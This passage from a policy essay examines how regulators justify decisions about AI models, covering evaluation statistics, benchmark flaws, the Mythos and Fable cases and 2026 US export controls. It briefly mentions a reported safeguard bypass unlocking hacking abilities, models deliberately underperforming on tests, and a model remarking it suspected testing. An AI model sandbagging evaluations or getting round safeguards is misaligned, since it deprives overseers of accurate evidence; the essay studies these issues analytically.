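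Officials can also respond to a duty to explain by using a different power. In their 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst studied the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency in the *State Farm* case. Congress created the agency in 1966 to write safety rules for all new cars. During the 1970s, the agency issued fewer major rules and relied increasingly on recalls, which require manufacturers to repair defective cars.

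Mashaw and Harfst thought the courts were an important cause. In 1972 judges sent back the agency's rule on automatic restraints because it had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough, and in 1978 other judges rejected much of its rule on brakes for heavy lorries. The agency had to defend a rule by predicting how new equipment would work in vehicles not yet built, but it could usually defend a recall by showing only that a significant number of parts had failed, and judges generally supported it.

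Officials seem to have substituted one power for another. They moved towards recalls, the action whose evidence was easiest to present. Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls did much for safety, because defects cause only a small share of crashes, though later research suggests that recalls have some value. The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that a 10% rise in a car model's recall rate cut its accidents by a little under 1%.

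The agency might have slowed down even if no court had reviewed its reasons. Many of its first rules copied existing industry standards, so the easy ones came first. It also lost support in 1974, when angry drivers persuaded Congress to bar it from requiring cars that would not start until the occupants fastened their seat belts. Mashaw and Harfst also describe these political pressures, but a history of one agency cannot separate their effect from that of the courts.

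An AI regulator might likewise find it easier to act against one model after a run of documented incidents than to write a general rule based on a forecast. Waiting for incidents would work reasonably well for harms that begin on a small scale, such as bad medical advice, but poorly for a model that could help cause a disaster the first time somebody misused it.

### What the drug regulator said it would accept

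*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had told e-cigarette makers in advance what kind of evidence it wanted. Since 2016 the agency has required them to prove that selling their products is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It said in guidance and at public meetings that it did not generally expect them to run long-term studies. In 2021 it refused large numbers of applications for flavoured liquids, saying that the companies had not provided a randomised trial, a study following users over time, or similarly strong evidence that these liquids helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did.

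Two small companies sued, and the full Fifth Circuit ruled for them in 2024. The majority accused the agency of changing its requirements after the companies had applied. It cited an internal memo from July 2021, which the agency later withdrew, proposing a "fatal flaw" review in which staff would check only whether an application contained the right type of study. Such a check is easy to understand and quick, and speed mattered because companies had applied for more than six million products. But it doesn't show whether the application as a whole is convincing.

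The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider people who relied on the old one. The justices found the refusals consistent enough with the earlier guidance, because the FDA had never promised that weaker studies would be sufficient. The FDA had also called companies' marketing plans critical and then decided the applications without reading them. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake had made any difference.

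The FDA would probably have refused the same products even if it had not had to give reasons, because it was worried about teenagers and had a huge backlog. But the companies would not have learned what evidence was missing or been able to compare the refusals with the guidance. The ruling gives agencies a reason to keep their guidance vague, since the FDA won largely because it had not committed itself. An AI regulator could protect itself in the same way by never saying which evaluations would be enough, but companies would then have to guess which tests to run.

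### Publishing rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining what is wrong with the application. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so the public usually had to rely on what the company chose to announce. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, all for products it had since approved. In September it released 89 more, including letters about products it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. Staff remove trade secrets and other confidential material before publishing the letters.

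The best evidence of what secrecy had concealed comes from FDA staff, who could read the letters before the public could. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters declining to approve drugs with the companies' press releases. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the letters' 687 statements about problems with the applications, or 14%. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, and only one company disclosed this.

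The letters therefore give doctors, investors and rival researchers a much more accurate account than they had before. No study appears to have established whether publishing them improves the FDA's decisions. Reviewers already had to explain their objections to the company, but now other people can read those explanations too. Reviewers might respond by checking their reasoning more carefully, or they might leave out doubts they could not prove. In that case, the letters would contain fewer objections based on judgment and more based on missing studies or failed statistical tests.

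Researchers could look for such a change by comparing letters from before and after July 2025, but the FDA also lost thousands of staff that year, which could have changed the letters. European regulators would make a useful comparison because they have published their reasons for refusing medicines since the mid-2000s. Lurie and colleagues' method would also work for AI. If a regulator sent companies its reasons privately, researchers with access could compare them with what the companies told their customers.

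## What capability evaluations can and cannot support as reasons

When the FDA refuses a drug, it can usually cite trials on the kind of patients who would take it. Most of an AI regulator's evidence will come from tests of what a model can do, and the regulator will have to infer from them what would happen after release.

Suppose testers tell a model 50 times to break into a simulated company network, and it fails every time. A regulator that allowed the model's release would have to write something like, "The model failed 50 times, so it lacks the skill, so releasing it is unlikely to lead to serious attacks, so we allow it." Each of these inferences depends on assumptions that the test did not check.

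Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed making developers write these assumptions down. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more powerful AI. For models that already exist, they named three assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm (threat modelling).
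- The proxy tasks, which stand in for crimes nobody can safely attempt, are a good measure of the real thing.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability (elicitation).

Developers would have to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts would check them. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is people misusing the model. Testers can learn what criminals know, and a company can give testers a version of the model without the safeguards that criminals would face. But a model acting on its own might find methods that no human has considered, and Barnett and Thiergart did not see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions in that case.

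### From a score to a capability

A model that fails 50 times in a row might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, testers would see this many failures in a row less than one time in 20.

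| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Users will make far more attempts than testers can. If the true success rate were one in 1,000, a test of 300 attempts would have about a 74% chance of producing no successes, but 10,000 attempts by users would produce about ten.

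The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test conditions match real use. If testers made five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model's success depended almost entirely on the task, they would have learned little more than they would from one attempt at each. The limit would then be closer to 26% than to 5.8%.

Real capability tests can be as small as ten attempts per model. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a simulated attack on an industrial network called Cooling Tower. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Even if Mythos Preview and one of the other models were equally able, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

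Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. In the tests that Epoch AI collected, the British institute reports how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. OpenAI reports whether it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts on one test and in 16 on another. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score about 10% by the British method and 72% or 81% by OpenAI's. Both methods are valid, and counting repeated attempts makes sense because a determined attacker can keep trying. But a regulator that published the percentage without the number of attempts would mislead its readers.

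The wording of a test can also change a model's score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests from a standard safety test, phrasing the instructions around each request in 20 ways. Most models' refusal scores varied by at least 5 percentage points across the phrasings, and one model's varied by 20. Only about a quarter of the comparisons between phrasings were statistically significant, so some of this variation may be chance, and the models were much smaller than the ones that worry governments. Still, if a regulator set a pass mark of 90%, a change in capitalization might decide whether a model passed.

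Stanovsky and colleagues contrast capability evaluations with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so nobody can say how far an evaluation result holds beyond the test conditions.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, can go wrong in more places. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) argues that the errors compound. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when developers write the tasks, 80% when they simulate the users and 75% when they score the results, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% overall. Caban accepts that this is a rule of thumb. Nobody had published the data needed to estimate the scoring stage for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups.

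The evidence for errors at the separate stages is firmer. In one test that Caban cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. In another, changing the software that played the customer moved success rates by up to 9 points. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent tests and found that 26 reported no measure of whether graders agreed more often than they would by chance. This omission matters because two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time.

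These errors can mislead a regulator in either direction. An agent that passes by doing nothing looks more capable than it is, which could lead a regulator to restrict a harmless model. El Filali and Bedar describe the opposite error, in which a model fails because the instructions leave out a file location that the grading software expects. A regulator might take the low score as reassurance.

Even old and popular tests contain mistakes. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that nearly every large developer has used, and found that 63 of 69 disputed answer keys were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those errors affect just over 1% of the questions, which would hardly matter for a weak model but could reverse the order of two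 strong ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information to grade the other four.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which Barnett and Thiergart warned would defeat any attempt to bring out its full ability. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it thought it was being tested. This is only indirect evidence about capability scores, because those tests examined how the model behaves, and a model can suspect a test without failing it on purpose.

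### What the tests leave out

A regulator that calls a model safe because it passed its tests assumes that the tests covered the dangers. The most widely quoted evidence on test coverage is *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025). It used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by which of the worrying capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the language model's sorting agreed well with that of human experts.

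Most of the questions concerned false statements, social bias or unreliable performance. Only 31 tested skill at cyberattacks, and 17 tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, which are the abilities people usually have in mind when they worry about losing control of AI.

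Caban says that the entire public benchmark corpus has no coverage of these abilities, but Prandi and colleagues studied only six benchmarks. One tests for social bias, one tests for false statements, and the other four test general knowledge and reasoning. MMLU, one of those four, supplied 59% of the questions. The study left out coding tests and the confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside groups. Tests of these abilities do exist. In April 2025, for example, the British institute published RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks related to self-replication. Epoch AI found about fifteen cyber benchmarks, one of which contains 898 real software flaws.

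Counting questions is a crude way to measure coverage, because a single simulated attack can be more informative than 1,000 exam questions. The study still shows that a long list of well-known benchmarks is a poor reason for a release decision. A company could truthfully report that its model had answered almost 200,000 questions relevant to the Code of Practice, and this might impress a judge, even though the answers would provide almost no evidence about the worst dangers.

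Some dangers are hard to test because people disagree about how to define them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews definitions of "loss of control" in AI research and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and reports no consensus that policymakers could put into practice. A regulator that cited loss of control as its reason for restricting a model would have to say which outcome it meant, so that the company could tell what evidence might answer the concern.

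### From a capability to real harm

The next step depends on an assumption about the proxy tasks, which changes with the regulator's decision. A regulator that allows a model because it failed a proxy task assumes that nobody could use such a model to cause the real harm. Barnett and Thiergart concentrate on this assumption, which is false if there is another route to the same harm. A regulator that restricts a model because it passed assumes that a model able to do the proxy task could also do the real task, where defenders respond and equipment breaks. Officials need different evidence for the two decisions, even when they cite the same test.

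The gap between test results and practical performance is easiest to measure in ordinary work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do and had people grade the results against the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard on any task.

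An official who had only the index would have treated the two models as equally capable. The hand-graded results are more informative about work, but they come from only a few tasks at one organisation and are harder to check, because a reader has to trust the graders' standards. A month earlier, the top models on the same kind of tests were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with an average of 65%, and they were also close on the index. So the index is not always misleading, but officials cannot tell from the number alone when it is.

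One reason for the gap is that developers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. Because abilities that are hard to grade may never get a score, something like substitution can happen before a regulator sees any evidence.

A single overall score can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would probably care more about the software score, and would have to explain why.

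### What the scores showed about Claude Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous. It claimed a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to exploit them. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and found strong support for only half of Anthropic's claim.

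The evidence was clear that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined its 15 or so benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had seen a tie partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because many of the tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

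The maximum score on a test is not always 100%. The designers of one test estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allowed the kind of attack it asked for, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model with a raw score of 40% would therefore have succeeded on about 62% of the achievable tasks. An official who quoted only the raw score would be accurate but would make the model look much weaker than it was.

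The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws was ambiguous. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, as companies began using the model to check their software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the rise may be due to more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

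In one widely repeated test result, Mythos Preview turned a known bug in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Anthropic's previous model. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had tested the model on an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its critical defences. Nearly all the successes used the same two bugs, which have since been fixed, and full success became less common when Anthropic removed them. The 72% figure was correct for that narrow test, but it would have been a poor reason for a decision about attacks on the browsers people actually use.

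Similar limits apply to the more realistic tests run by the British institute, UK AISI. It found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, but testers had told the model to attack and given it network access. The result is good evidence about what a criminal might do with the model after getting inside a weakly defended company, but weaker evidence about whether the model would attack anyone unprompted.

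Evidence from capability evaluations can also go out of date within months. In June, Epoch AI recommended ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in a browser component, as one of the newer tests that could still distinguish between strong models. By October, GPT-6 Astra was in use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the test. A regulator that had cited a model's ExploitBench score in June as its reason for a restriction would soon have had to explain whether the same reason applied to Astra and, if not, why not.

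None of these scores can show how much harm would follow. Epoch AI thinks wide access to Mythos-level skill would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks, but this is a forecast based on how attackers and defenders might respond. The sceptics' point about GPT-5.5 is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a few quiet weeks after one release have the same weakness as a short run of failed tests.

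### Reasons that rest on ignorance

The last step, from expected harm to a decision, depends on what the regulator does when the evidence is inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its internal policy required these safeguards for a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every previous model, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it.

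In one small trial, people writing a plan to obtain a biological weapon scored 63% with Opus 4's help and 25% with only the internet. The difference was too small to prove a grave new danger, but it was a sensible ground for caution. A regulator that could publish only positive findings of danger could not have published anything about Opus 4.

Anthropic's reason was good largely because Anthropic had set out in advance, in its policy, what it would do if the tests were inconclusive. Without such a rule, "we could not rule it out" comes close to the bare appeal to "substantial uncertainty" that the Supreme Court rejected in *State Farm*. To make the reason adequate, a regulator would have to say what it tested, what result would have reassured it, why it did not wait for better evidence and what burden the precaution imposed. Anthropic's precautions imposed a fairly small burden because they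 were mainly better protection against theft and filters aimed at a narrow set of questions about weapons, and the model stayed on sale. The same evidence would be a much weaker reason for withdrawing the model.

A reason of this kind can also apply indefinitely. If officials restrict one model because they cannot rule out a danger, they will find it even harder to rule the danger out for the next, more capable one. They would then have to restrict every later model or explain the difference, by Schauer's argument about consistency. If officials state what evidence would be enough, companies can try to provide it, and officials can drop the restriction if the fear proves exaggerated.

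Barnett and Thiergart would go much further than Anthropic did. They want regulation that could stop development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions, and for high-risk systems they want those assumptions to hold with very high probability. But they also argue that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about models acting on their own. Together, these positions would come close to a ban on developing such models. A government might have good reasons for a ban, but if it justified the ban by finding a company's paperwork inadequate, it would be presenting a policy choice as a technical one, as the EPA did with ozone.

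Barnett and Thiergart's argument is stronger for decisions about models that do not exist yet. Developers plan to look for precursors, the simpler skills they expect to appear before dangerous ones, and to stop or add safeguards when they find them. This works only if the precursors come first, and early enough for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart found no method for showing either. The estimate that Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of trend gives their doubts some support, since a regulator that had timed its safeguards to the trend would have been seven months late.

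### How much evidence should come first

Researchers disagree about whether governments should wait for better evidence before regulating. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. It calls for more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. Members of Congress from California made a similar argument against SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, when they told Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

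Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard would lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Companies decide what to disclose, and lawyers advise them to keep engineers' safety worries out of emails that might later appear in court. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The paper mentions the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine safe flights before it broke apart in 1986. By the calculation used above for failed attacks, that record is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

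They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. Five of Bommasani's co-authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. That is a fair criticism of the article, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison does not show this either, because governments have also acted on weak evidence about risks that turned out to be small.

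The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had also asked for registration, testing and incident reporting, though without saying what regulators should do about them.

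A revised version of their article, published in *Science* in 2025, put more weight on policies that generate evidence. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, also led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites Casper's paper and influenced SB 53. That law consists almost entirely of process rules, so both camps have largely got what they wanted on this point.

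Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of process rules. They may be right that the burden of registering a few extra systems is practically negligible. But the duty to justify large federal contracts also looked like simple paperwork, and the number of awards fell sharply. Requiring developers to document their tests may also push them towards the tests that are easiest to document, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests.

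Both sides accept that evidence matters for orders to restrict or withdraw a model, but they still disagree about how much is enough. The standard of proof determines whether the 50 failed attacks are a reason to release the model. If the law allows officials to restrict a model only after someone has shown that it can do the damage, the failures support release. If the developer has to show a success rate below 1%, the failures do not support release, because they would also be consistent with a rate of 5.8%. If an official published only the score, readers could not tell which rule had decided the case.

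## Government decisions on AI models in 2026 and the reasons given for them

In 2026 American officials blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, blocked two of its models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. They did not publish a test score, or the rule they applied to it, in any of these cases. Outsiders have had to work out the reasons from leaked letters, court papers, a congressional hearing and anonymous remarks to reporters.

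| American decision | Evidence behind it | What the public could read | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: the Defense Department calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The company's limits on military use and its conduct in the dispute | Officials' statements, later the court record | Federal courts in California and Washington |
| 12 June: the Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An unpublished assessment | A leaked letter naming legal powers | Narrow claims only |
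| 30 June: the Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | A new assessment and promises from Anthropic | Reporters' accounts of the letters | Nobody had much reason to sue |
| June: the government asks OpenAI to limit a launch | Unknown | OpenAI's announcement | None, because there was no order |
| From August: the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for early government review | A classified benchmark | The executive order, but not the framework | The order creates no rights |

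### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. This was the first time the US is known to have used export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a bulletin from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

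In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The order also covered people from every other country, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but their *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds as unprecedented.

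The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had held in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website, and Congress was considering a bill that would add power over remote access. Export control decisions are mostly exempt from ordinary judicial review, which would have required the department to acknowledge this change and give good reasons for it.

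### Conflicting accounts of the evidence

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that recalling models for findings like this would halt almost all new releases across the industry. The company added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results as the report that had alarmed officials. Anthropic wanted to put Fable 5 back on sale, so it had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

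Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a very different account from administration officials, who told reporters that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding and said it had damaged the government's trust. The two sides also disagreed about the phone calls. The official said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

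A third account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls. Members of Congress asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he said does such assessments. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said none needed to.

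Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes CAISI as the government's main AI testing unit and says it shares information about models' capabilities with the public, so CAISI's assessment of Fable 5 would be the natural document to publish. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That opinion is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. The account of that opinion also comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI was testing.

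These accounts would justify different decisions. If anyone could reach Mythos 5's full hacking ability through Fable 5, an immediate block was easy to defend, regardless of how Anthropic had behaved. If the workaround exposed only what weaker models could already do, blocking Fable 5 removed very little danger. If officials acted because they had stopped trusting the company, the obvious remedy was to set conditions on its conduct. The letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. This best fits a reported fear that a China-linked group might gain access, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* warns that this explanation rests on anonymous sources. Under the *Chenery* rule, the department would have had to choose its grounds in June and defend those same grounds in court.

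Officials had reasonable grounds for keeping the letter short. They believed that people could misuse a model already on general sale, and a detailed explanation might have shown them how. Officials could also reverse a block within days, but they could not reverse a successful attack. These reasons justify leaving out the technical details, but they do not explain why Lutnick could not have named the kind of harm he feared or the repair he wanted.

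Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for this kind of information on 18 June, in the 12 questions of Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the factual basis for the risk of military use, which tests the department had relied on, whether other available models had the same ability, and whether the department had judged all the models by the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who in the administration could restore access. A court applying *State Farm* would have asked several of the same questions, but the members could only request answers. They offered to hear them in a classified meeting.

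One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order and arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. The company dropped the case after the restrictions ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. So no judge decided whether using a model abroad counts as an export, and the department could make the same claim again.

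### Reasons for lifting the order

Lutnick gave fuller reasons for easing the restrictions than for the restrictions themselves. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and that he had concluded appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 blocked. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the danger lay in who was using the models, since the government had vetted Mythos 5's users and could not vet the general public.

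A second letter, dated 30 June, ended the restrictions on both models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick cited the department's updated evaluation and Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use. He kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

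Most of these commitments concern how Anthropic will behave, and some concern models that did not yet exist. They are a sensible response to a loss of trust but provide little evidence of how dangerous Fable 5 was at the end of June. That evidence came from Anthropic, which had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

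An official could easily understand and quote the 99% figure, but it measures protection against only one known technique. If 1% of attempts using that technique got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said the remaining cases did not give an attacker enough detail to be useful, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. Lutnick's letters, as reported, do not show whether he relied on the figure. Axios noted after the first letter that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

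Other pressures may also have influenced the decision. More than 100 security researchers had objected that the block was holding back defensive work, and some news outlets suggested that the government feared losing ground to foreign rivals. A government can legitimately weigh such concerns, but if they did affect the decision, officials left them out of the letters, as the EPA did with the cost of its ozone limit.

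### A delayed launch without an order

OpenAI's case in the same month left even less of a record. The company showed its next models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

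No agency issued a decision here, so no duty to give reasons applied. But companies were under some pressure to comply with the request. Kessler told Congress that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A regulator with a strict duty to explain its orders might rely more on requests like this one, much as the road safety agency turned to recalls when its rules became hard to defend.

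### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

The voluntary route comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. It told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they help the government choose.

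The order lets agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It also says that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence for new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that disagrees with the NSA's classification therefore has no appeal under the order. It can decline to take part, but after June it might reasonably doubt that declining was safe.

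The agencies finished the framework on time at the start of August. The White House then decided not to publish it and to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments. The White House reportedly accepted their request that the government not interfere when developers compare versions of a model during development. The largest companies therefore had something close to the consultation that comes with an ordinary rule, while smaller developers and outside researchers had none.

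The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. The exclusion may be practical because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the same fact is a reason to examine it carefully before release. If an agency had published the framework, it would probably have had to explain the exclusion. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the distinction could become hard to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones.

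The main argument for secrecy, given in the same article, is that detailed hacking tests could help criminals measure and improve their own systems. Secret tests may also work better, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers could find the wrong answers in MMLU because its questions are public. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

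Security is a weaker argument for hiding the rest of the framework. A list of the agencies involved, the steps in a review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners would not help anyone break into a network. Five Democratic senators made a similar distinction on 3 August, when they asked the administration for an unclassified explanation with a classified annex if necessary. Four days later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

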